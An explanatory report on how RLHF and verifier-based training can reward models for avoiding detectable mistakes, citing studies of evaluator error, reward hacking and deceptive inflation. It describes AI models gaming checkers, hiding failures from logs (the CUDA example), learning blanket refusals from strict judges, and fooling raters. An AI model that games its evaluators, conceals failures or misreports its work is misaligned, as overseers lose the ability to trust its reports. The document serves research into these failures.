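# How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Can Teach a Model to Avoid Detectable Mistakes Instead of Avoiding Mistakes

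## What RLHF rewards, and two rules a model can learn from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model trained on their judgements, rate highly. Developers use it for tasks that are hard to specify in code but fairly easy to judge by eye, and it is a standard step in building chat assistants. In one of the method's best-known failures, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried in 2017 to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of its movements looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the raters could estimate depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

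The raters watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the raters could not tell a hand that had reached the object from one that had only moved between the camera and the object. So the training rewarded any clip that a rater would take for a grasp, whether the hand had grasped the object or was only hovering in the right spot.

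### From judgements to behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the version of the three-step process that later work builds on. In the first step, a rater sees two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declares them impossible to compare. The contractors in that study took three to five seconds over an average pair. With a language model, the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the other one.

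People are far too slow to judge everything a model produces in training, so the second step fits another neural network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons, then converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

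$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. An answer's truth affects this calculation only through those choices. If raters pick a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 60% of the time, a well-fitted reward model gives the wrong answer a lead of about 0.4.

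Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. That assumption is reasonable for inattention, but it is a poor fit for the robot hand mistake, which anyone looking through the same camera would have made.

In the third step the model itself, which the technical literature calls the policy and writes as π, produces answers, receives scores for them, and shifts towards the kind that score well. Lambert gives the usual objective:

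$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average score. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made this method standard for language models, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

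As of 2026, many teams replace human comparisons with AI feedback, and according to Lambert nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model too, using a program that checks whether the answer matches the expected one or the tests pass. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes this as the same training loop with a different source of reward. Developers are also dropping the drift penalty, which the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, leave out. This report uses "evaluator" for whatever does the judging, whether a person, a reward model, an AI grader or a set of software tests.

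*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using automatic checks wherever possible, because a model finds the holes in a learned reward more easily. Lambert agrees that rewards based on such checks are much less prone to over-optimisation. But a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody, or increasingly some model, thought to include. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) note in *Rate or Fate?* that unit tests probe a limited set of corner cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a parallel point about feedback from AI graders, which reduces annotation work but still depends on human choices. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they turn up. They turn up fairly often. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports on a random sample of 300 code patches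 that had passed their tests during reinforcement learning. Of these, 87 were wrong, 97 were right, and the checkers could not settle the other 116. Even if every unsettled patch were right, 29% of the rewarded patches in that sample would be wrong.

### Four cases and two rules

An output is either correct or mistaken, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, which gives four cases. A model can learn two rules that treat these cases differently.

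| The output is | The evaluator | "Avoid mistakes" | "Avoid what the evaluator would mark as a mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | accepts it | allows it | allows it |
| correct | rejects it | allows it | forbids it |
| mistaken | accepts it (an accepted error, or hidden mistake) | forbids it | allows it |
| mistaken | rejects it (a detectable mistake) | forbids it | forbids it |

Developers hope to instil the intended rule, "avoid mistakes", but a model can also learn the evaluator-relative rule. The two rules are indistinguishable where the evaluator is right and lead to opposite judgements in the two middle rows.

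The reward depends on the evaluator's column of the table. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses this mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training against automatic checks. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. A model that gives 80 correct answers in 100 and no accepted errors earns the same reward as one that gives 50 correct answers and 30 accepted errors. Moya and colleagues assume for simplicity that the checker never rejects correct work, so the second row of the table is empty. Real evaluators do reject correct work, sometimes with odd results.

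A small programming task shows where the two rules agree and where they differ. Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the evaluator runs five tests, all of which happen to use lists of odd length. One candidate forgets to sort the list before taking the middle entry. It fails the tests, and both rules exclude it. A second sorts the list and takes the middle entry, or the average of the two middle entries when the length is even. It passes, and both rules allow it. A third sorts the list but always takes a single entry. Only the intended rule excludes it, because it passes all five tests but gives wrong answers for about half the lists it might be given.

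Replacing the tests with a human rater would not necessarily help. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, uses code as its example of work that raters can't reliably evaluate, since a rater who only reads a program may be unable to tell whether or how it will run.

The training score doesn't show which of the two rules a model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a well-aligned model and one that pursues the grader's approval can look identical while a grader is watching. One remedy is to use a second evaluator that played no part in training. *MiRL* (2026), which describes a method for correcting misbehaviour in agents that work in a computer terminal, does this. It measures how often the trained model repeats four misbehaviours, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was used in training,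 and by Qwen3.8-27B, which was not. The rate fell under both judges, which is decent evidence that the model had learned more than how to get Gemini's approval.

How much a second judge helps depends on whether its blind spots differ from the first judge's. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared four AI judges from four laboratories on factual questions. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A second judge like these is still useful, but its errors are far from independent of the first's.

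### Hidden mistakes that persist and hidden mistakes that grow

The evaluator-relative rule allows hidden mistakes but doesn't require them, so a model can follow it in two ways, one of which does much more damage than the other.

In the passive form, training puts no pressure on hidden mistakes and they persist. The drift penalty makes this precise. For the objective above, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e* raised to its score divided by β, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing an accepted error *e* with a correct answer *c* to the same prompt gives

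$$\frac{\pi(e \mid x)}{\pi(c \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,e) - r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the two answers score the same, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays where it started. Take a model that, on the median task, begins with 30 correct functions in every 100, 10 that fail only on even-length lists, and 60 that fail the tests. If training eliminates the 60, the model ends up with 75 correct and 25 hidden mistakes. It has become far more useful. One in four of its accepted functions is wrong, just as before. (Real training only approximates this optimum, because an update that favours one answer also moves the probabilities of others. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective fixes the ratio at all.)

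In the active form, the model gives up correctness for a better appearance, and hidden mistakes increase. Suppose raters grade the median function by reading it, and they prefer the wrong version 60% of the time because it is short and tidy, while the right one needs an extra branch for even-length lists. The reward model then scores the wrong version about 0.4 higher. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the ratio of wrong to right versions by more than fifty. A model that began with one wrong version for every ten right ones would finish with more than five wrong versions for every right one.

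Casper and colleagues describe how the same incentive arises in ordinary conversation. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and sounding confident can earn better ratings, so the training rewards models for fooling raters wherever raters can be fooled.

Tests that return only pass or fail can also reward hidden mistakes, even though a hidden mistake can never score higher than a correct answer. If honest attempts at a hard problem pass only some of the time, a shortcut that always passes earns more reward on average. Moya and colleagues cite a case from inductive reasoning, in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained against an automatic checker often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule. The checker accepted the lists because it tested only whether the examples had the right labels.

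So a score can rise for quite different reasons. *EvalSafetyGap* says that with learned rewards in general, the real target can improve, stagnate or get worse while the proxy improves, and that measurement is needed to tell which has happened.

A model can also make the same hidden mistakes because it can't do better. A model that has never encountered the convention for even-length lists will write the same faulty median function. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can change what the evaluator would catch, for example by adding a visible test with an even-length list, and see whether the model then writes the correct version.

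Yue and Vance ran a cleaner check of this kind, for the row of the table where the evaluator rejects correct work. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an AI judge's verdict as the reward. One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, all of which it had answered correctly beforehand. When they blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions, which shows that it still knew most of these answers but had learned a rule against giving them.

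However, in the same experiments, when a judge rewarded a wrong answer to a single question, the model memorised that answer and almost none of the effect carried over to new questions. A model apparently learns a rule from an evaluator's errors only if they have a pattern it can recognise, such as doubt about a whole topic.

"Rule" here describes a model's behaviour and doesn't imply intention. Højmark and colleagues reserve "reward-seeking" for a narrower and more worrying case, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They also give the example of a model that, out of habit, always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. It can collect the reward for passing without ever reasoning about how anyone awards it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly describes current systems as seeking apparent success,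 and attributes much of this to a jumble of motivations that did well in training rather than to coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage.

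## Kinds of evaluator error and what each one rewards

The former capitals example suggests that a model learns a rule from an evaluator's errors only when those errors follow a pattern, so the number of errors is not enough to predict what the model will learn.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic evaluators for reinforcement learning and sorts the errors by structure. A random error, such as a rater pressing the wrong button, can depend on whether the answer is right but on nothing else about the question or the answer. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. When a feature leads the evaluator to approve wrong answers, the model can exploit the error if it can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

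Systematic errors are easy to mistake for random ones. Casper and colleagues list lapses of attention and pay per item, which tempts raters to skip checks, among the causes of bad human feedback. The resulting errors can be systematic because raters tend to skip the same checks. If none of them checks references, invented references pass every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that even a rater's temporary state during labelling distorts the labels systematically. Errors that come from missing information, like those in the robot hand experiment, are also systematic.

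### Why predictable errors pay

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and earns a point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's label. The evaluator mislabels 100 of them. If all 100 errors are random, a model that always answers correctly matches 900 labels. No other strategy does better on average, because the model can't tell from a question whether its label is wrong.

Now suppose that 60 of the errors are random and 40 are predictable, because the evaluator believes a common misconception that affects 40 of the questions. A model that always tells the truth still matches 900 labels. A model that repeats the misconception on those 40 questions and tells the truth on the other 960 matches 940. The evaluator is 90% accurate in both cases, and the extra 40 matches come entirely from errors that the model can predict.

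To put this generally, let *q(x)* be the chance that the evaluator's label on question *x* is wrong, given whatever the model can recognise about the question. Telling the truth earns 1 − *q(x)* on average and giving the opposite answer earns *q(x)*, so the opposite answer pays only where *q(x)* is above one half. The most that a model can gain by following the evaluator instead of the truth is

$$\text{gain} = \sum_{x} \max\bigl(0,\; 2q(x) - 1\bigr)$$

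When all the errors are random, *q(x)* is 0.1 on every question and the gain is zero. When 40 are predictable, *q(x)* is 1 on those 40 questions and about 0.06 on the rest, and the gain is 40. The errors don't have to be perfectly predictable. An evaluator that gets 70 out of 100 medical questions wrong also offers a gain of 40. If it gets only 40 of the 100 wrong, and the model can't tell which 40, truth-telling is still the best rule for medical questions.

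So overall label accuracy is a poor guide. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time and errs at random gives a model no reason to depart from the truth. An evaluator that is right 98% of the time, but always wrong about one small topic, gives it a reason on every question about that topic. (Whether training actually finds the rule that scores 940 is a separate matter.)

The one-half threshold applies to yes-or-no labels. A model that writes its own answers can choose what kind of answer to attempt, so bluffing earns more reward whenever bluffs pass more often than honest attempts. If bluffs pass 40% of the time and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, training favors bluffing even though the evaluator catches most bluffs.

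Random errors do have a cost, which is a weaker training signal. If an evaluator approves a share ρ⁺ of mistaken answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a mistaken one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

With 10% wrong approvals and 20% wrong rejections, *J* is 0.7, and correct answers still earn far more reward than wrong ones. In the theoretical analysis by Rad, Filom and colleagues, a model keeps learning as long as *J* is positive, but more slowly as *J* shrinks, and gets worse once *J* is negative. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 study in which Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under clean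 rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the reward on 30%, even though *J* was still 0.4, so the theory is incomplete.

### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections affect a model that writes its own answers quite differently, although the 1,000-question calculation treats them alike. An evaluator that rejects a correct answer will usually accept another correct answer, or the same one in different notation, and the model can switch to that. A wrong approval rewards the model for an incorrect answer and gives it little incentive to find a better one.

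In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by adding faults to an otherwise exact checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models stopped using it and then reached roughly the score they would have reached without the fault.

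Wrong approvals did more damage, and the amount of damage depended on what triggered the approval. One faulty checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with "Certainly" and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% with the sound checker. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing imitation Python code and inventing the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

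Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that a checker's error rate can be misleading. They first used a checker that accepted answers within a set distance of the true sum, whether too high or too low. They then changed it to accept errors in only one direction, up to the same distance. The one-sided checker approved fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced worse models. They attribute this to the checker pushing the models towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

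Some systematic wrong approvals do little harm because the model never learns to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaks in Zhang's work on leaky test suites inflated the training score by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests. Even if a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, the model may be unable to learn which wrong programs will pass.

Wrong rejections teach a model to avoid answers that are right but look wrong. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic, so the wrong rejections only slowed their early progress and gave each an odd writing habit.

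A model can't work around an evaluator's error so easily when the evaluator rejects every correct answer on a topic. Training then reinforces whatever other response earns a reward, such as the "I don't know" that Yue and Vance's model adopted. Casper and colleagues describe a similar pressure on human raters, who can come to prefer evasive or empty answers when asked to select text that meets certain constraints. These ratings teach the model that frank, correct answers are risky.

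Even rejecting correct answers over ordinary formatting differences does some lasting harm. Xu and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi include, raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5 by correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections.

### How often people miss mistakes

The most often cited measurement comes from Saunders and colleagues (2022), who asked people to evaluate summaries written by a model. Casper and colleagues report that the evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

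Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a more controlled test. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 about each problem, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's questions and wrong on one.

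The participants finished with 71% accuracy, below the 75% they would have had by copying the model's initial answers. On the questions that the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer, so 62.5% of its mistakes went uncorrected. Only 40 of those 72, about a fifth of the 192, found the right answer by questioning the model. In 20 of the other cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and another dozen were due to luck, slips or outside knowledge.

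GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards. A stronger one would make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining ones would be easier to spot. Access to outside information did not solve the problem either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked long GPT-4 answers by researching them online, and became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong.

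Expert evaluators also make mistakes. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience to review an AI grader's scores for teaching videos and rate how far they agreed with each score. They had secretly changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, keeping only changes that a viewer could catch from the video. When an altered score was compared with a sound one, the experts had rated the altered score as more doubtful about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is rough because there were only 26 planted errors. The experts had already watched and scored every video, which is more care than most training data gets.

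Errors in the preference labels that RLHF trains on are harder to measure because the labels have no answer key. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 18.4% of a random sample as mislabeled, but that figure depends heavily on which models do the judging. Of the 191 errors Gemini confirmed in the audit, only 38 remained when models from three providers all had to agree.

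A reward model trained on such labels adds errors of its own. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that an open-source reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected in 26% of HH-RLHF pairs, even after training on that dataset. GPT-4 Turbo, which they used as a separate labeller, agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had consistently ranked as people did, but on only 34% of those it had consistently ranked the other way. The two models were trained independently, yet they disagreed with the human labels on largely the same pairs. Either the human labels on those pairs are bad or the models share a bias, and the comparison doesn't show which.

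Fitting a reward model filters out some random error. If raters mistakenly pick the worse answer 10% of the time, the better answer still wins 90% of its comparisons and gets the higher score. But a shared preference for long answers remains, because in the data it looks the same as a preference for better answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that a small, specialised group of human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a language model can easily imitate.

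### Which way automatic evaluators err

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key seldom approve a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones for trivial reasons. A checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

AI graders more often err towards approval. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares evaluators with human labels on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and finds that an AI judge passed 39.9% of the episodes that human labelers had marked as failures. None of the study's four evaluators judged whether agents had followed company policy better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

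| Evaluator and task | Mistaken work it approves | Correct work it rejects | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI grader, the same mathematics problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI judge, customer-service agents | 39.9% | 1.8% | *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* |

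The AceMath row is an exception to the pattern, and so is a result in *LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents. On one of its benchmarks, human reviewers overturned 294 of an AI judge's 3,768 verdicts, and 293 of those were wrong rejections, often of correct answers that were worded differently. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what the evaluator checks and who built it. Software tests, for example, usually err by accepting bad programs, but when language models wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

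Several studies find recognisable patterns in AI graders' errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) finds that AI judges are lenient towards students' solutions that follow a plausible path or reach the right result. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were approvals of wrong answers. These judges also rejected some correct solutions written in uncommon notation.

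Giving the grader a reference solution fixes only part of this. In the physics marking experiments of *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graders with a correct reference solution caught wrong answers that had looked plausible, but wrong rejections of correct answers rose from 9 to 12. When the reference solution was false, in some cases all five graders marked a correct answer wrong because it didn't match.

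The most exploitable evaluator errors are cruder. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues in which AI judges approved responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. These responses fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 6% of the time. Such responses almost never appear in a normal sample of answers, so a standard accuracy test would miss the problem.

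### Graders that share a model's mistakes

An AI grader often makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

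Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. In training, such a judge would reward a model for stating a misconception they share and penalise it for giving the right answer instead. The model wouldn't need to learn anything about the judge to get this reward, because it already makes the same mistake.

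*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a related weakness in tests on flawed answers that need repair. A model acting as judge preferred the better repair 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the flaw itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed a user's feedback to do so. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge answers the question first and uses its own answer as a reference. This improves its judgments when its answer is right, but when its answer is wrong, it judges worse and may penalise correct answers.

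Adding judges from other companies helps less than expected because their errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known right choices. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation. Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models, so a weaker judge can add more independent evidence than another strong one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds the same overlap between language models and models built specifically to make decisions. Its data can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training and overly literal reading of the grading criteria.

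Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the loss. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these shared errors, the judges called something a contradiction when it wasn't, although contradictions made up only a sixth of the correct labels. A model trained on the panel's verdicts could learn to overuse the contradiction label too, and all nine judges would mark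 those errors correct.

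## What an evaluator teaches when it sees only part of the work

Even an evaluator that reasons well can reward the wrong behaviour if it sees too little. The raters of the robot hand had only flat images, and a person rating an AI agent's work may have only a log file or a closing summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation, called partial observability, with a mathematical model. The paper works out what standard RLHF rewards when the evaluator has to guess what happened, and how far a learning system could correct for the guessing.

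### True return and apparent return

In the model, a task produces a sequence of states, *s*, which includes everything that happened, whether or not the evaluator saw it. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the sequence's true return, *G(s)*. This is how good the evaluator, judging by their own values, would consider the sequence if they knew all of it. *J(π)* is the average true return of a policy π, with each sequence weighted by how often the policy produces it.

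Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator who sees everything is noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational), so their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true returns in place of scores. The full formula multiplies the difference in returns by a constant that sets how consistent the choices are. A learner that knows how often the evaluator prefers one sequence to another can use the formula to calculate the difference in the sequences' returns. With enough comparisons, it can reconstruct *G* up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

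Now suppose that the evaluator sees only an observation *O(s)*, such as a log, and that several different sequences could have produced it. The evaluator forms a belief *B(s′ | O(s))*, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have happened, and judges the work by its expected return under that belief. This is the apparent return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\bigl(s' \mid O(s)\bigr)\, G(s')$$

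Standard RLHF does not model the evaluator's belief. It treats the evaluator's choices as comparisons of true returns, so it infers *G*_obs from them instead of *G*. Given unlimited comparisons, its optimal policy is the one with the highest average apparent return, *J*_obs. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

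The apparent and true averages match when the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and updates perfectly on each observation. Such an evaluator may misjudge individual cases, but the errors cancel out. No real rater has that knowledge, and training keeps changing the policy the rater would need to know.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error on a sequence into two parts, at most one of which can be above zero:

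$$E^{+}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\bigr), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\bigr)$$

*E*⁺ is the overestimation error and *E*⁻ the underestimation error. Averaging both over the sequences that a policy produces, and marking the averages with a bar, gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

If work is either right or wrong and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, the overestimation term is the share of accepted errors and the underestimation term is the share of correct work that the evaluator rejects. Moya and colleagues' formula is the special case in which the evaluator never rejects correct work.

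So a policy can raise its apparent return by doing better work, by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates its work, or by reducing how much the evaluator underestimates it. Two failures follow from this, each defined by comparison with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the evaluator overestimates its return by more than the reference policy's, and its apparent return is also higher. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because the policy systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require the model to intend the false belief, or even to represent it.

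A policy shows overjustification if, compared with the reference policy, the evaluator underestimates it less but its true return is lower. It gives up true return to look good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going over last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

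Their main theorem is that if standard RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The theorem assumes a noisily rational evaluator, unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation, and observations fully determined by the states. The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true return is larger. Since that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must be higher, underestimation lower, or both.

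Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. Writing Δ for the gap *J*_obs − *J*, and π_obs and π* for the learned policy and the best one,

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^{*}) \;\geq\; J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

A worse policy can be rated above a better one only if the evaluator's error favours the worse policy by at least the difference in their true returns.

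The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it gives no estimate of how often RLHF produces a worse policy or how much worse that policy will be. An overrated policy also isn't necessarily a bad one. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the evaluator overrates the learned policy but it is still the best available, and another in which the evaluator underrates the learned policy but it is still the wrong choice.

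### How a silent log can reward concealment

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and failing subtracts 5. A concealed failure subtracts 6 instead, because the evaluator dislikes having failures hidden. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time.

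An agent that reports honestly gets 11 when CUDA installs and −4 when it doesn't, for an average of 3.5. An agent that suppresses error messages gets 11 and −5 in the same two cases, for an average of 3, so honest reporting is better by the evaluator's own values.

But the evaluator never sees the −5, because after a concealed failure the log confirms that the drivers were installed and has no entry for CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 they give an openly reported failure. Concealment then appears to average 4.5, against 3.5 for honesty, so standard RLHF selects concealment. The evaluator's error has shifted by 1.5 in favour of concealment, which is actually worse than honesty by 0.5,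 as the inequality allows.

The outcome depends on *h*, the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when they see a silent log. They value such a log at 1 − 6*h*, which is more than −4 whenever *h* is below 5/6.

| Suspicion of a hidden failure | Value given to a silent log | Apparent average, concealment | Apparent average, honest reporting | Policy that RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
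| 20% | −0.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | concealment |
| 50% | −2.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | concealment |
| 83.3% | −4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | either |
| 90% | −4.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | honest reporting |

Even an evaluator who suspects that four out of five logs with no reported errors hide a failure rewards concealment, because such a log leaves some chance that nothing went wrong, and reporting the failure removes that chance.

Disliking concealment more strongly helps only if the evaluator sometimes suspects it. An evaluator who never suspects concealment will reward it regardless. If a hidden failure is *r* worse than an open one, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), so raising *r* from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 83% to 50%.

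Training also makes the evaluator's belief outdated. Once the agent has learned to conceal, it always attempts CUDA, so every silent log comes from a hidden failure. An evaluator who knew this would value the silent log at −5, and concealment would appear to average 3, its true average.

### When suspicion makes things worse

Making evaluators more suspicious, as the CUDA table might suggest, can cause a different failure called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, since trying to install CUDA without hiding errors averages −2.5. But stopping leaves a silent log, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values it at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the honest attempt, and the agent gives up 3.5 in average return to avoid looking like one that hides failures.

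If the evaluator is less suspicious, RLHF again selects concealment, and no level of suspicion makes it select stopping. An agent that stops always leaves a silent log, while an agent that conceals its failures leaves a visible success if CUDA installs and a silent log if it doesn't. Stopping therefore never looks best as long as CUDA has any chance of installing.

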